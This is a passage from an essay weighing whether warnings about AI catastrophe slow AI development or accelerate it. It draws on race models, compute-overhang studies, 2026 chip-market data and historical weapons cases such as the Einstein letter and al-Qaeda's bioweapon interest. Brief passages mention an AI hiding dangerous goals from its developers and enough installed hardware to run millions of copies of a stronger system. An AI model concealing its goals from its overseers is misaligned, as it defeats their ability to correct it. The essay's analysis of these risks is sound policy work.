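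Social pressure can help slow AI development even where people disagree about the danger. Few people wear Victorian clothes in the street, even if they find them more attractive than modern ones, because it would seem strange. People also enforce some norms they don't fully believe in because they fear what others would say if they didn't. In the same way, widespread unease about AI could affect which jobs researchers take, what companies allow and which laws pass.

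On this account, warnings work by making private worries public. The typical machine-learning researcher in the surveys Grace cites put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 5–10%. A researcher who believes this may keep building because nobody else seems to be stopping. Grace thinks many such people need help organising more than they need convincing. Grace also guesses, without much evidence, that persuading the ten most relevant leaders of AI laboratories would slow development considerably. Krueger (2026), in a commentary for *Fortune*, gives the public a larger role, arguing that people can't rely on AI companies to protect them and must demand that the companies and the government do so.

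Some researchers use the term "risk awareness moment" for the point at which concern about extreme risks from AI has grown enough to make drastic measures possible. Who needs to be concerned depends on the measure. A safety agreement between companies may require concern only among their leaders, whereas a national law requires it among people in government and perhaps much of the public. An AI accident or a book could cause such a moment.

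Reaching that point doesn't guarantee that anyone acts. Two governments may both want limits on AI but not trust each other to keep them. People who learn of the danger may also learn of the benefits, such as a much longer life, and decide that the gamble is worth it. AI might also advance too quickly for the public to change its mind.

According to a theory from 2026, governments could act on AI before a disaster, although many people assume they will act only after one, much as Chernobyl led to better nuclear safety. Politicians could usually wait for other disasters because their own lives weren't clearly at stake, but a single AI incident could kill everybody, including them. If they understood this, according to the theory, they would treat AI as seriously as a possible war with a rival power. Anything that makes them pay attention is therefore important, including minor incidents and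 public statements such as the 2026 open letter *Pacing the Frontier*.

Its historical evidence is less encouraging. Governments understood the destructive potential of nuclear weapons before anyone had detonated one, but several responded by trying to build the bomb. After the war, the United States and the Soviet Union both said they wanted complete nuclear disarmament, but they couldn't agree on the details. A government can hope to use a bomb only against its enemies, while an AI that nobody controls would threaten the government that built it. For fear to produce restraint, leaders have to believe in that danger to themselves, not just that AI is powerful.

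People who wait for a disaster could also learn the wrong lesson from it. According to *Will there be warning shots?*, from the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, an AI capable of killing everyone would not make a clumsy attempt that people could survive and learn from. Any earlier disaster would probably involve a much weaker system. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, for instance, AI companies might say they had to rush ahead to build a better defence. If this argument is right, people would have to understand the larger danger from argument, before seeing an example.

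Several objections to slowing down are about what would happen if people tried. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, whom Grace quotes, expected attempts at regulation to fail because almost everyone likes scientific research and the jobs and cures it brings. He also thought such attempts would make AI researchers see safety advocates as enemies. Grace replies that the researchers don't want to destroy the world either, and that many of them already consider the risk serious.

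Grace is also less worried than most about clumsy laws, since slowing a broad activity takes much less understanding than improving it. Even a short delay could be valuable. Each extra year gives the world's eight billion people more time to do something useful about the problem, and public opinion can change within weeks, as it did when Covid-19 spread in February 2020.

A harder objection is that pressure slows the most careful companies and countries, so the reckless finish first. Grace tested this with a more detailed model than the simple race games. In one scenario, Bob puts everything into speed. An AI built with no safety work has a 7% chance of causing doom and a further 7% chance of locking the world into something mediocre. Alice can race too, with an even chance of winning, or she can put everything into safety, in which case she certainly loses but half of her safety work carries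 over to Bob.

If Alice races, the combined 14% risk remains whoever wins. If she works only on safety, she gets Bob halfway to full safety, which on a simple reading cuts the risk to about 7%. Bob then wins every time instead of half the time, and Grace assumes he has a 5% chance of wasting a good outcome. That adds about 2.5 percentage points of risk for Alice, less than the safety work removes, so she still gains by refusing to race.

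Grace says these models probably aren't very good. The result also depends on Bob using Alice's work. If he ignores it, she gains nothing by giving up the race.

In a related argument about weapons research, Bostrom suggested that a country with a large military lead might be wise to develop new weapons slowly, because its secrets may leak faster as the gap widens. Speeding up would then give both sides more destructive weapons sooner without increasing the lead. A government that responds to a warning about AI by trying to extend its lead could make the same mistake.

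### The trouble with keeping quiet

People who value warnings also argue that silence would leave AI to those who don't worry about it. *The Counterfactual Quiet AGI Timeline* describes a fictional world where nobody took AGI seriously outside science fiction. DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic don't exist, and investment starts much later. Cloud companies sell businesses language models as dull infrastructure for answering customers and negotiating prices, and they add dashboards when the models cause harm.

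Somebody in the story still discovers that larger models work much better. By early 2027, companies are investing billions of dollars in models and training them on far better hardware than existed when real companies did the same. AI takes over one business process after another, and safety seems urgent only when it is probably too late.

The story's author says it isn't evidence, and its fast ending depends on invented events, including deals that make hardware more plentiful by spreading advanced chipmaking technology to several companies. But the argument for silence has a gap that the story illustrates. A world without warnings might have started developing AI later and still had less time to prepare, because nobody would have used the extra years to work on safety.

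Silence also affects the people who build AI. *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* argues that developers who underestimate their systems take too few precautions. For example, they might trust a reassuring test result because they wrongly assume that the model can't tell a test from the real world. The essay therefore rejects the idea that saying less is the safe default.

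An organised attempt at silence might not work because, as Bostrom warned, concealing an idea can draw attention to its value. Many people at AI companies follow the safety debate, and they would probably notice if well-known critics suddenly stopped discussing a technique. Physicists who withheld fission research from publication during the Second World War ran a similar risk.

Bostrom also says that when a subject attracts cranks, serious academics may avoid it to protect their reputations, which leaves important research undone. If careful people stopped talking about catastrophic AI, the public would hear about it mainly from cranks and from people selling AI.

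Those who fear acceleration can accept all of this and still ask people to be careful about what they emphasise. Choosing which true things to say first hides nothing, so there is no secret for an adversary to notice. Karnofsky gives this kind of advice in *Spreading messages to help with the most important century*, which is meant to leave listeners asking whether everyone might lose, not only whether the right people will build AI first.

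Karnofsky also wants people to explain how an AI could develop dangerous goals and hide them from its developers. Someone who has heard only that AI is dangerous may see a few problems fixed, decide that the danger has passed and support developing AI at full speed. Karnofsky wants listeners to understand the problem well enough to defend a reasonable position in a detailed argument. He thinks most people will achieve this better through repeated conversations with those they know than through messages that spread widely online.

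This advice is hard to combine with a campaign for strict laws. Long conversations can reach the heads of a few companies, which would be enough if Grace's guess about ten leaders is right, but not most voters. A movement that needs millions of people to worry at the same time has to use short messages, and it can't control what people leave out when they repeat them.

### Questions the evidence can answer

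The three views lead to different expectations about five matters of fact:

1. **Is there a lot of hardware that a newcomer could use?** A warning can cause a sudden advance only if the people it alarms can get enough compute.
2. **What happened when people warned of other dangerous technologies?** Governments and scientists may have raced, held back or carried on as before.
3. **Did warnings help create the leading AI companies?** If they did, the size of the effect depends on how soon commercial investors would have paid for similar work.
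4. **How have governments, companies and the public responded since 2023?** Supporters of restraint expect laws and public pressure that actually slow development. Those who fear acceleration expect more spending and rivalry, while those who think commerce decides expect little change of either kind.
5. **Does slowing down lead to a faster jump later?** If it does, the restraint that warnings make possible will buy less time than it seems to.

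## How much unused hardware there has been, and how much there is now

The argument against warnings assumes that the hardware for a much more powerful AI already exists. Past hardware surpluses are easier to measure than present ones, because a programmer can run recent software on an old computer and see how much better it performs than the software of the time did. People have tried this with chess and a standard problem in logic.

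### New software on old machines

In 1997 IBM's supercomputer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion. Its program was simple by later standards, and its strength came mostly from the speed of its 30 processors and 480 chips built only for chess. In *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020), a forum contributor, hippke, asked how small a computer could have beaten Kasparov with better software.

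hippke used Stockfish 8, a strong chess program from 2016. Such programs examine a great many positions before each move, and a slower computer gets through fewer of them in the same time. Limiting the number of positions therefore imitates an old machine without the trouble of finding one. hippke simulated 10,000 matches in which Stockfish played slowed-down copies of itself and a series of older programs. The results gave each speed a rating on the Elo scale, which chess players use to measure strength. Old benchmark tests then linked each speed to a processor and a year.

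Kasparov's rating was about 2850. Stockfish 8 fell below that level only when hippke slowed it to 68 million instructions per second, and the Intel 486DX4, a desktop processor from 1994, ran at 70 million. With the right program, an ordinary desktop computer could have beaten Kasparov three years before the supercomputer Deep Blue did. At the widest gap, the programs of the day needed hardware slightly more than ten years newer, or 100 to 1,000 times as fast, to match Stockfish 8 on the older hardware. hippke thought the compute estimates might be off by 20%, and certainly by less than 50%, which is small compared with that gap.

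This result is hard to apply to the debate about warnings because nobody had Stockfish 8 in 1994. The program drew on two more decades of ideas about chess programming. A person who warned in 1994 that desktop computers could beat the world champion would have been right, but the warning would not have given anyone the program. The argument against warnings is about what hardware could do with known techniques, whereas hippke measured what it could do with techniques discovered later. A later reviewer of the post pointed out that, by hippke's measure, every field whose algorithms improve has an overhang.

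Programmers may also have needed faster machines to find the better methods, or may have designed those methods for faster machines. Paul Christiano raised this possibility in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* and offered a prize of up to $10,000 for a convincing experiment. hippke's results give the idea some support, since the modern program's advantage shrank on the slowest machines, those of the 386 era. Leela Chess Zero, a program built around a neural network, needed about twice as much compute as Stockfish 8 to play at the same level on a 1990s processor.

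hippke tried to answer Christiano by running the test the other way round, with an old program on a new computer. The first attempt used Rebel 6, a program from the 1990s, and failed because Rebel lost all 1,000 of its games against a modern Stockfish, which makes it impossible to say how much worse it is. The second attempt, which *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* reports, compared the Stockfish of 2013 with that of 2021. The older version needed 32 times as much compute to play as well as the newer one. Over the same eight years, good desktop processors had become about eight times as fast. Counted in doublings, software contributed five and hardware three. hippke concluded that better algorithms explain 50–70% of the improvement, though the games were all very fast ones, lasting 30 seconds or less.

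Fichte, Hecher and Szeider (2020), in *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving*, used real old computers. A SAT solver takes a logical formula and looks for a way to make its variables true or false so that the whole formula is true. The researchers set up a contest between recent solvers on a computer from 1999 and old solvers on a computer from 2019. Each program had 15 minutes for each of 200 problems. They also ran the two obvious control cases, and the four averages are worth seeing together:

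| Average number of problems solved | Computer from 1999 | Computer from 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Three solvers from 1996–2003 | 53 | 80 |
| Three solvers from 2016–2019 | 94 | 191 |

New software alone added 41 solved problems to the original 53, and new hardware alone added 27. Together they added 138, about twice the sum of the separate gains. Grasp, the oldest solver, solved 73 problems on the old computer and only 76 on the new one, so twenty years of faster chips barely helped a program of that design. The best modern solvers solved about half as many problems on the 1999 computer as on the 2019 one. The old computer therefore had some unused capacity, but a limited amount.

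Fichte and colleagues warned that the result might not hold for other sets of problems. They had to choose problems that the old computer could load, which ruled out some of the enormous ones given to modern solvers.

Other research found a larger role for hardware. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022) examined chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil exploration, and attributed 49–94% of the improvement to computing power. It also found that steady gains in performance required exponential increases in computing power. If each tenfold increase raises performance by one step, a hundredfold surplus raises it by two, so a very large compute overhang may produce only a moderate gain in ability.

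The surplus in chess never produced a sudden leap either. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* looked for jumps in the rating of the best program between 1984 and 2018. The most notable, in 2008, was equal to about four years of ordinary progress. Throughout the period, better software would have played stronger chess on the same hardware, but the software improved gradually, so nobody could use up the surplus all at once.

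### AlexNet and GPT-3

Chess shows what old machines could have done with techniques discovered later. The argument about warnings depends on a different kind of case, in which the techniques were already published and somebody finally ran them on enough hardware. Modern AI has two famous examples.

In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, of the University of Toronto, entered a neural network later known as AlexNet in an annual contest for recognising objects in photographs. Its five guesses included the right object about 85% of the time, compared with about 74% for the runner-up. Yann LeCun had used the same type of network to read handwritten digits in 1989, and the training method was even older. The team added some refinements and trained the network for five or six days on two gaming graphics cards that had cost about $500 each when new.

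The main obstacle was disbelief, as the second premise of the argument requires. Most specialists in computer vision didn't expect neural networks to beat the methods they had designed by hand. Lack of money wasn't the obstacle, and neither was a shortage of chips, which ordinary computer shops sold.

But the surplus was recent. The gaming cards had gone on sale in late 2010, and the contest's collection of more than a million labelled photographs was only a few years old, so someone advocating neural networks in 2000 would have had neither.

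The roboticist Hans Moravec had foreseen the pattern, as the writer Gwern recalled in the discussion under Jones's 2020 essay, *Are we in an AI overhang?* Moravec assumed that nobody would give AI researchers a supercomputer until AI had proved itself, so the field would have to wait until a graduate student could buy enough computing power for about $1,000. If he was right, disbelief automatically produces an overhang. By the time AI succeeds on the $1,000 machine, companies and governments own far bigger ones, which they can use for AI as soon as they are persuaded that it works.

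AlexNet also allows a rough comparison with chess. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2025) cites work finding that by 2019 better methods had cut the compute needed to match AlexNet by 97.7%, a factor of about 43. The price-performance of machine learning chips doubles roughly every two years, so this saving equals about eleven years of hardware progress. With the methods of 2019 and the right photographs, somebody could have trained a network as good as AlexNet for the same money in about 2001. The figure is close to hippke's ten years and open to the same objection, because nobody in 2001 knew the methods of 2019.

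OpenAI's GPT-3, from May 2020, is a closer match to the overhang in the argument about warnings. Gwern's *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020) describes it as an obsolete design from early 2018, trained in the simplest way possible on text that would fit on a laptop. Its size was new, at 117 times that of its predecessor, GPT-2. The compute was unremarkable, at about twice the estimate for AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program from 2017. Gwern had expected the benefits of size to be fading by then and was surprised that they were not.

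Jones expected the large technology companies to respond within months with projects a hundred times larger. Each of them spent about $20 billion a year on research and development, enough to pay for GPT-3's $5 million of compute 4,000 times over. Jones thought few of the possible obstacles would last long. For instance, a model a thousand times larger would need about 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) of text, but the world's 130 million books alone contain more than that. Connecting hundreds of thousands of chips seemed harder, and Jones acknowledged that working out how might take more than a few months.

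Nine months later, nobody had announced anything close to a hundredfold increase. Jones now called the essay "shrill" and wrote that "reality has substantially undershot my fears". The money was still there, but persuading the people who controlled it had proved much harder than expected. Jones had expected others to react to GPT-3 in roughly the same way, but knew of nobody else who had dropped everything to work on AI safety because of it.

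Gwern had predicted the lack of response, arguing in the comments on Jones's essay that competitors could copy OpenAI fairly easily but lacked "the courage of their convictions". In Gwern's view, DeepMind believed that researchers would have to reproduce the brain's abilities one module at a time, each needing its own inventions. Google's other AI group, Google Brain, was too practical to spend heavily on a speculative theory. Gwern argued that OpenAI had less money and fewer people, and would lose to DeepMind anyway if it didn't take a risk on a different theory. It therefore bet on the one its rivals disdained, that simple networks become intelligent if they are made large enough.

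This is good evidence that belief in scaling was the bottleneck in 2020, because rich companies had the hardware, a published method and a competitor's working example, and for some time they still didn't build similar models. This is much weaker evidence that a warning could have convinced them. Even GPT-3 didn't do so quickly, and a system that anyone could try is more persuasive than an argument. By 2022, after two more years in which larger models kept working, Gwern thought that both DeepMind and Google Brain had moved a long way towards scaling. OpenAI, which already believed in scaling, released GPT-4 in March 2023. Pilz and colleagues note that it was probably the first model whose training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, which is at least thirty times the figure for GPT-3.

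Readers of Jones's essay worried that it was an attention hazard. One called it, in effect, a persuasive case for other companies to compete with OpenAI, which the reader considered more altruistic than most. Jones replied that any technology executive could ask why a competitor had a capability that theirs lacked. Another reader answered that having a thought is different from acting on it, and gave the example of carmakers, who had known for fifteen years that the future was electric but had still been slow to change. The moderator who chose the essay for wider circulation had also considered the risk, but decided that many machine-learning researchers already held Jones's view, that the next essay to make the case would probably say less about safety, and that Jones's had already spread to other sites.

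The projects the essay predicted did not appear on its schedule, so as far as outsiders can tell, it did not do the harm its readers feared. One case can't show that such essays are always harmless, and an essay on an internet forum is a poor test of what happens when a head of government or a billionaire takes up the subject.

### The shortage of 2026

The unused capacity of 2020 went well beyond the chips that AI developers owned. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026), an article in an AI newsletter, describes what was available just before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Factories were making close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mostly for video games, and could switch to designs better suited to AI. Vast amounts of text were already digital. Most office work had moved to computers, so AI systems could do some of it without anyone rebuilding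 the workplace first. The article compares this to the early 1990s, when the World Wide Web spread quickly because computers, modems and telephone lines were already in place.

Companies have since used up much of this slack. According to Second Thoughts, the world's AI computing capacity has grown 1,000-fold since the beginning of 2022. That number is probably too high, or at least doesn't fit the same article's statement that capacity doubles every seven months. Doubling at that rate from January 2022 to the spring of 2026 would give about 170-fold growth, while 1,000-fold growth would require doubling about every five months. Records for the early years are also limited. For example, the research group Epoch AI has tracked the chips Google designs for itself only since 2023. It seems safe to say that capacity has grown at least 100-fold in four years.

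Sales of AI computing power have grown more slowly since 2023. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling about every nine months. Epoch AI estimates that it grew roughly sixfold in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

By January 2026 the world's AI chips had the combined computing power of more than 15 million H100s, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026). The H100 is an Nvidia chip that companies bought in large numbers in 2023, and it can perform about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second. Training GPT-3 took about 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations. Running at their full theoretical speed, all the world's AI chips could have repeated that training in about 20 seconds.

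But hardly any of this hardware was idle. Second Thoughts wrote in spring 2026 that demand had been growing faster than supply. The main cause was AI agents, programs that work on a task for minutes or hours after a single instruction. An engineer running several of them can easily use more computing in a day than a casual ChatGPT user does in a year. AI companies tightened their usage limits or began charging by use.

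Rents for old chips rose in 2026, which suggests that little capacity was going spare. Chips normally lose value as better ones appear, and if a lot of old hardware were unused, its owners would have to rent it out cheaply. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reported figures that the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz published in the autumn of 2026. Since January, rents had risen 35% for the H100 and 160% for the H200, a later chip of the same generation. Even the six-year-old A100 cost more to rent than it had at the start of the year. Observer's *Even Nvidia’s Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang’s Rubin Chips* (2026) reported that Nvidia told investors in November that some customers renewing long rentals of its older chips had agreed to pay up to twice the original rate.

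Within a few weeks, the market weakened. On November 30, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described "a sudden overhang of supply". NOWnews' *AI算力市場變天？*, a Chinese summary of the report, adds that long-term rents for some of Nvidia's most advanced chips had fallen 30–40%. At one event for trading chip contracts, 59% of participants wanted to sell and 23% wanted to buy. Hourly rents for the B200, a newer chip, fell 8.8% between November 8 and 24, then recovered slightly by the end of the month.

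This is an overhang in the stock-market sense, meaning goods that sellers can't sell at the price they want. The B200's hourly rent had risen 120% between January and the autumn, so a fall of 8.8% from that level would still leave it at about twice the January price. Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, continued to say that the world had built far too little computing capacity. But a shortage can end abruptly, and renting many chips may be easier in some months than in others.

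### Who could still use the hardware

For the leading AI companies, the overhang that Jones described is mostly gone. Their executives no longer regard language models as blue-sky research, and they are buying chips about as fast as factories can make them. They could still move chips from serving customers to training a larger model, but they would lose the income those customers bring. The companies already know they have this option, so they wouldn't learn of it from a warning.

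The reserve of factory capacity is shrinking as well. Second Thoughts cites an analyst who expected AI to take more than half of the world's production of DRAM, the standard type of computer memory, in 2026 and 69% in 2027. By 2030 AI may be using most of the world's advanced chip production. After that, chip makers would have to build new factories to expand the supply for AI, because they could no longer divert enough capacity from phones and games.

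A newcomer in 2026 is in a worse position than the Toronto team was in 2012. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The shortage favours large buyers, who can secure supplies through long contracts. One professional graphics card cost about $8,565 at its launch in March 2025 and $16,000 in August 2026, according to The New Indian Express' *NVIDIA GPU price rise pushes up AI infrastructure costs*.

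Governments can be short of hardware too. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimated that a large Huawei site in Inner Mongolia had 7% of the capacity of the world's largest site, which SpaceX owns in Tennessee. A Chinese leader who ordered a crash programme in response to a warning would quickly run into that limit.

Money and chips may not be enough to produce a leading model. Second Thoughts estimated that developing one now costs several billion dollars. Meta and xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had spent that much without producing a leading model, and xAI was handing over one of its giant data centres to Anthropic because xAI couldn't use it. Known techniques seem to include a good deal of know-how that never appears in published papers.

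Over a longer period, falling costs let more developers reach a given level of performance, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. For example, training a program to sort photographs with 93% accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021. But cheaper chips and better methods also let each developer get more for the same money, which is called the performance effect. Because this includes the richest developers, they tend to reach every new capability first.

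Suppose a small company can spend a hundredth of what a leading one spends. At the rates given earlier, the cost of a given capability falls nearly fourfold a year, so the small company can match the leader's present system in about three years and five months. By then the leader's methods and chips will also be a hundred times better value than today's, so the small company will be as far behind as before if the leader's budget hasn't changed, and further behind if it has grown.

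The leader's advantage can disappear when extra performance stops being useful. Programs could read handwritten digits with more than 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, and after that, spending more improved them very little. Some dangerous abilities might have a similar ceiling. An AI good enough to help design a pathogen is still dangerous even if a better one exists elsewhere. Pilz and colleagues also point out that some such abilities may never have needed much compute. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about a thousandth as much compute to train as GPT-3.

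In their model, everyone gets the efficiency gains equally and uses only AI models they trained themselves. In practice, companies keep some methods secret, which slows newcomers. But newcomers can download open-weight models, which developers publish for anyone to run or modify. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that the best open-weight model was only six to seven months behind closed models at finding and exploiting security flaws. Someone who starts developing AI because of a warning can build on an open-weight model for a small fraction of its original cost.

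So a newcomer has little chance of using the hardware to suddenly overtake the leaders with known techniques, but more and more people can use it to repeat what the leaders did recently. That is a serious problem for anyone trying to keep careless people from getting dangerous AI. Warnings add little to this problem, because costs will fall with or without them.

A new technique could change this if it let a small amount of hardware do what now takes a great deal. Researchers need surprisingly few chips to look for one. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, listed 36 improvements to the first and largest stage of training that were used in two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated the compute used in the experiments that introduced each one. Eight H100 chips would have been enough for about half of them. The researchers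 who invented the transformer, the design behind almost all current language models, used one machine with eight older chips. Eight H100s at full speed could repeat every experiment in their paper in less than an hour and a half.

Barnett, who works at MIRI, studied whether limits on compute would slow research and concluded that they would not slow it dramatically unless they were very tight. The same numbers mean that a government or investor alarmed by warnings could run a serious search for better methods even during a chip shortage, though they might not find any.

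The figures are lower bounds on the compute the inventors used. They come from published successes and leave out failed experiments, whatever the leading companies have kept secret, and often the later work of checking that an idea still helps in a large model. Among the improvements that needed significant compute, the amount required grew about 2.5-fold a year, much faster than chips get cheaper. On that trend, a typical improvement in 2028 would need around 1,000 H100s.

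If researchers need ever more compute to find better methods, they can't find most of them until the chips are available, so hardware can't get very far ahead of software. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) built a model on this assumption in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. They measured ability by the length of the software tasks that an AI completes half the time, which had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In their model, the growth rate of ability is proportional to that of compute, so if compute grows half as fast, so does ability. Using OpenAI's projections of its own spending, they estimated that AI would manage month-long tasks in 2033, four years later than if the trend continued.

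The conclusion depends heavily on this assumption, as the researchers acknowledge. It rules out AI systems taking over the research and finding better methods without more chips. If they can do that, or if a person has a very good idea while working on a small machine, the new method could use all the installed hardware at once. The overhang would then be of the oldest kind, enough hardware to run many copies of a system, and it would be far larger than in 2020. A reader of AI Impacts guessed that GPT-4 needed eight chips per copy. At that rate, 15 million H100s would support nearly two million copies.

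Counting chips may understate the number. Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold. Nearly all of that capacity is now used for paid work, but its owners could switch it to a better AI as soon as they had one.

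## What happened when people warned of other dangerous technologies

Nobody can observe how AI would have developed over the past twenty years without the warnings about it. People who argue about whether warnings backfire therefore cite older technologies, mostly weapons, where one person's alarm seems to have given another person the idea. In each case it matters who heard the alarm, whether they would have acted anyway, and whether they got what they wanted.

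### Al-Qaeda and biological weapons

In late 2001 Alan Cullison, a reporter for the *Wall Street Journal*, bought two computers in Kabul. The seller claimed they came from the office of Muhammad Atif, al-Qaeda's military chief. They contained a message to Atif dated 15 April 1999 from Ayman al-Zawahiri, later Osama bin Laden's deputy and successor. Zawahiri had been reading about chemical and biological weapons, and wrote that "we only became aware of them when the enemy drew our attention to them". He said the enemy had done this by repeatedly worrying aloud that people could make such weapons from easily available materials.

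This is the clearest documented example of what Bostrom calls an attention hazard, the harm that comes from drawing people's attention to a potent idea. Zawahiri did not name the warnings he had in mind. René Pita and Rohan Gunaratna, writing in 2009 for West Point's Combating Terrorism Center, suggest that one came from William Cohen, the American defence secretary. In November 1997 Cohen held up a five-pound bag of sugar on television and said that the same amount of anthrax, spread over Washington, would kill half the city's people. Leitenberg (2005), in *Assessing the Biological Weapons and Bioterrorism Threat*, is more certain that Zawahiri meant this broadcast, and calls Cohen's prediction greatly exaggerated.

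Al-Qaeda's interest may have other explanations. George Tenet, a former head of the CIA, traced it to the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which released nerve gas in the Tokyo subway in 1995. If Tenet was right, al-Qaeda was responding to an attack, which is closer to a demonstration than to a warning. Al-Qaeda also wanted weapons of mass destruction before Zawahiri wrote his message. *Al-Qaeda and WMD Terrorism* (Harmouch, 2025) reports that al-Qaeda paid $1.5 million for uranium in Sudan in the 1990s, and that in 1998 bin Laden called acquiring such weapons a religious duty. The warnings may therefore have steered an existing ambition towards biological weapons rather than created a new one.

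The programme began in May 1999 with a budget of $2,000 to $4,000. Zawahiri thought hiring a specialist would be the quickest and cheapest approach. The first one, a Pakistani microbiologist, achieved little and complained about the lack of money, and Zawahiri dismissed him in 2000. His successor had only a bachelor's degree. In October 2001 the American invasion of Afghanistan forced al-Qaeda to abandon its laboratory.

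Leitenberg went through the declassified papers and found no sign that the group had ever obtained a dangerous organism. But an American government commission reported in March 2005 that the programme was more advanced than intelligence analysts had believed and might have acquired several biological agents as early as 1999. The commission relied on classified reports and acknowledged doubts about their reliability. Harmouch also thinks al-Qaeda had the technical ability, and attributes its failure to the American campaign against it.

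Aum Shinrikyo's record makes the technical obstacles look more important. Peter Bergen, in CTC Sentinel (2026), writes that the cult had tens of thousands of followers, hundreds of millions of dollars and recruits from among Japan's best scientists. It spent four years trying to make biological weapons and failed. Its nerve gas attack on a crowded subway killed 13 people.

Zawahiri had picked up the idea from his enemies that such weapons were easy to make, which may help explain the tiny budget. An exaggerated warning can attract people to a weapon and mislead them about how hard it is to build.

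### Szilard's attempt at secrecy

The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard began worrying about nuclear weapons in 1933, five years before anyone discovered fission, the splitting of uranium nuclei. He patented the idea of a nuclear chain reaction and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. He also wanted physicists to share dangerous results only with colleagues in a few trusted countries. According to Weart's 1976 history, *Scientists with a secret*, the leading British physicists responded coolly. They thought, correctly, that Szilard's proposed reaction would not work, and they suspected that he was after money.

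News of fission reached Szilard in New York in January 1939. A chain reaction was possible only if each splitting nucleus released enough neutrons to split others. When Szilard urged Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep any such finding secret, Fermi replied, "Nuts!" In February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot, whose group in Paris was working on the same question. He raised the possibility of bombs and said a cable would follow if the Americans agreed on any restrictions. No cable came, and in March the French published their discovery that fission releases neutrons.

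Szilard then came close to succeeding. Fermi disliked secrecy but went along with a majority of his colleagues, and the main American physics journal held back their papers. Prominent British physicists supported the plan. Niels Bohr joined despite doubting that it would work, but Joliot refused.

Weart found several reasons for this refusal. Joliot believed in open science, and his team could hardly imagine everyone keeping to a pact that, as far as they knew, came from two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group. They also needed to publish first to attract money for industrial nuclear power, and an American news release had wrongly suggested that their main result was already public. On 22 April they published an estimate that each fission released between three and four neutrons. The paper convinced many physicists, but the true figure is about 2.5, so it made a chain reaction look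 easier than it was.

Scientists in Britain and Germany soon approached their governments. Two days after the paper appeared, the Hamburg chemist Paul Harteck and a colleague wrote to the German army about a possible new explosive. They wrote that the first country to use it would have "an unsurpassable advantage over others," as quoted in Literary Hub's *Inside the International Race to Invent the Atomic Bomb*. A physicist also alerted the education ministry, which convened a group of experts on 29 April.

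There is good evidence that the French paper set off these official programmes, but the paper reported a measurement and contained no warning. Szilard privately warned people who were already working on fission. His warnings did not give Joliot the idea, though they also failed to restrain him.

Harteck's letter is harder to classify, because it told an army that a terrible weapon might be possible. He seems to have wanted research funding. *Werner Heisenberg and the German Uranium Project* (Kant, 2002) quotes a 1967 interview in which Harteck said that pure science got no support in Germany and that the army had money. The army took four months to reply. The project it eventually ran never involved many more than 70 to 100 scientists, and Germany did not build a bomb.

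### The Einstein letter and the fear of a German bomb

After trying to stop physicists from publishing, Szilard decided to alert the government of the United States, his adopted country. He drafted a letter to President Franklin Roosevelt, which Albert Einstein signed on 2 August 1939, warning that a uranium bomb might be possible and that Germany might be working on one. Roosevelt responded by setting up a committee.

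The committee did very little. When it met in April 1940, the only answer Szilard got about secrecy was that the scientists could censor themselves if they wished. The United States began serious work on the bomb only after British scientists calculated that it would need far less uranium than most physicists had assumed. Their findings, the MAUD report, reached the Americans in the summer of 1941, and Roosevelt approved further work in October.

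Einstein's letter is the most famous example of a warning that started an arms programme, but it probably sped up the bomb's development much less than its fame suggests, because the British report would have arrived without it. The fear that Germany would get the bomb first mattered more than the letter. Kant traces the American, Soviet and other programmes to that fear, and refugees from Hitler had also made the calculation that led to the British report.

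The fear of a German atomic bomb was reasonable in 1939 but turned out to be mistaken. In late 1944, American investigators in Europe learned that Germany was far from building one. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the American project after hearing that the Germans had given up. Almost everyone else stayed, and the project went on to produce the bombs dropped on Japan.

### What Flyorov read in the silence

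Szilard's campaign for secrecy eventually succeeded in the United States. In 1940, as German troops overran France, the physicist Gregory Breit persuaded journal editors to send him papers on fission before publication, and a committee of scientists held back the sensitive ones. Fermi reluctantly withheld a measurement showing that carbon would work in a nuclear reactor. German scientists made the same measurement, got it wrong and chose heavy water instead, which they never had enough of. Weart thinks that publishing Fermi's measurement might have changed the course of the war.

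But Georgy Flyorov, a young Soviet physicist serving in the armed forces, noticed that Americans had stopped publishing papers on fission. He correctly concluded that they had a secret project, and in April 1942 he wrote to Stalin urging him to restart Soviet research.

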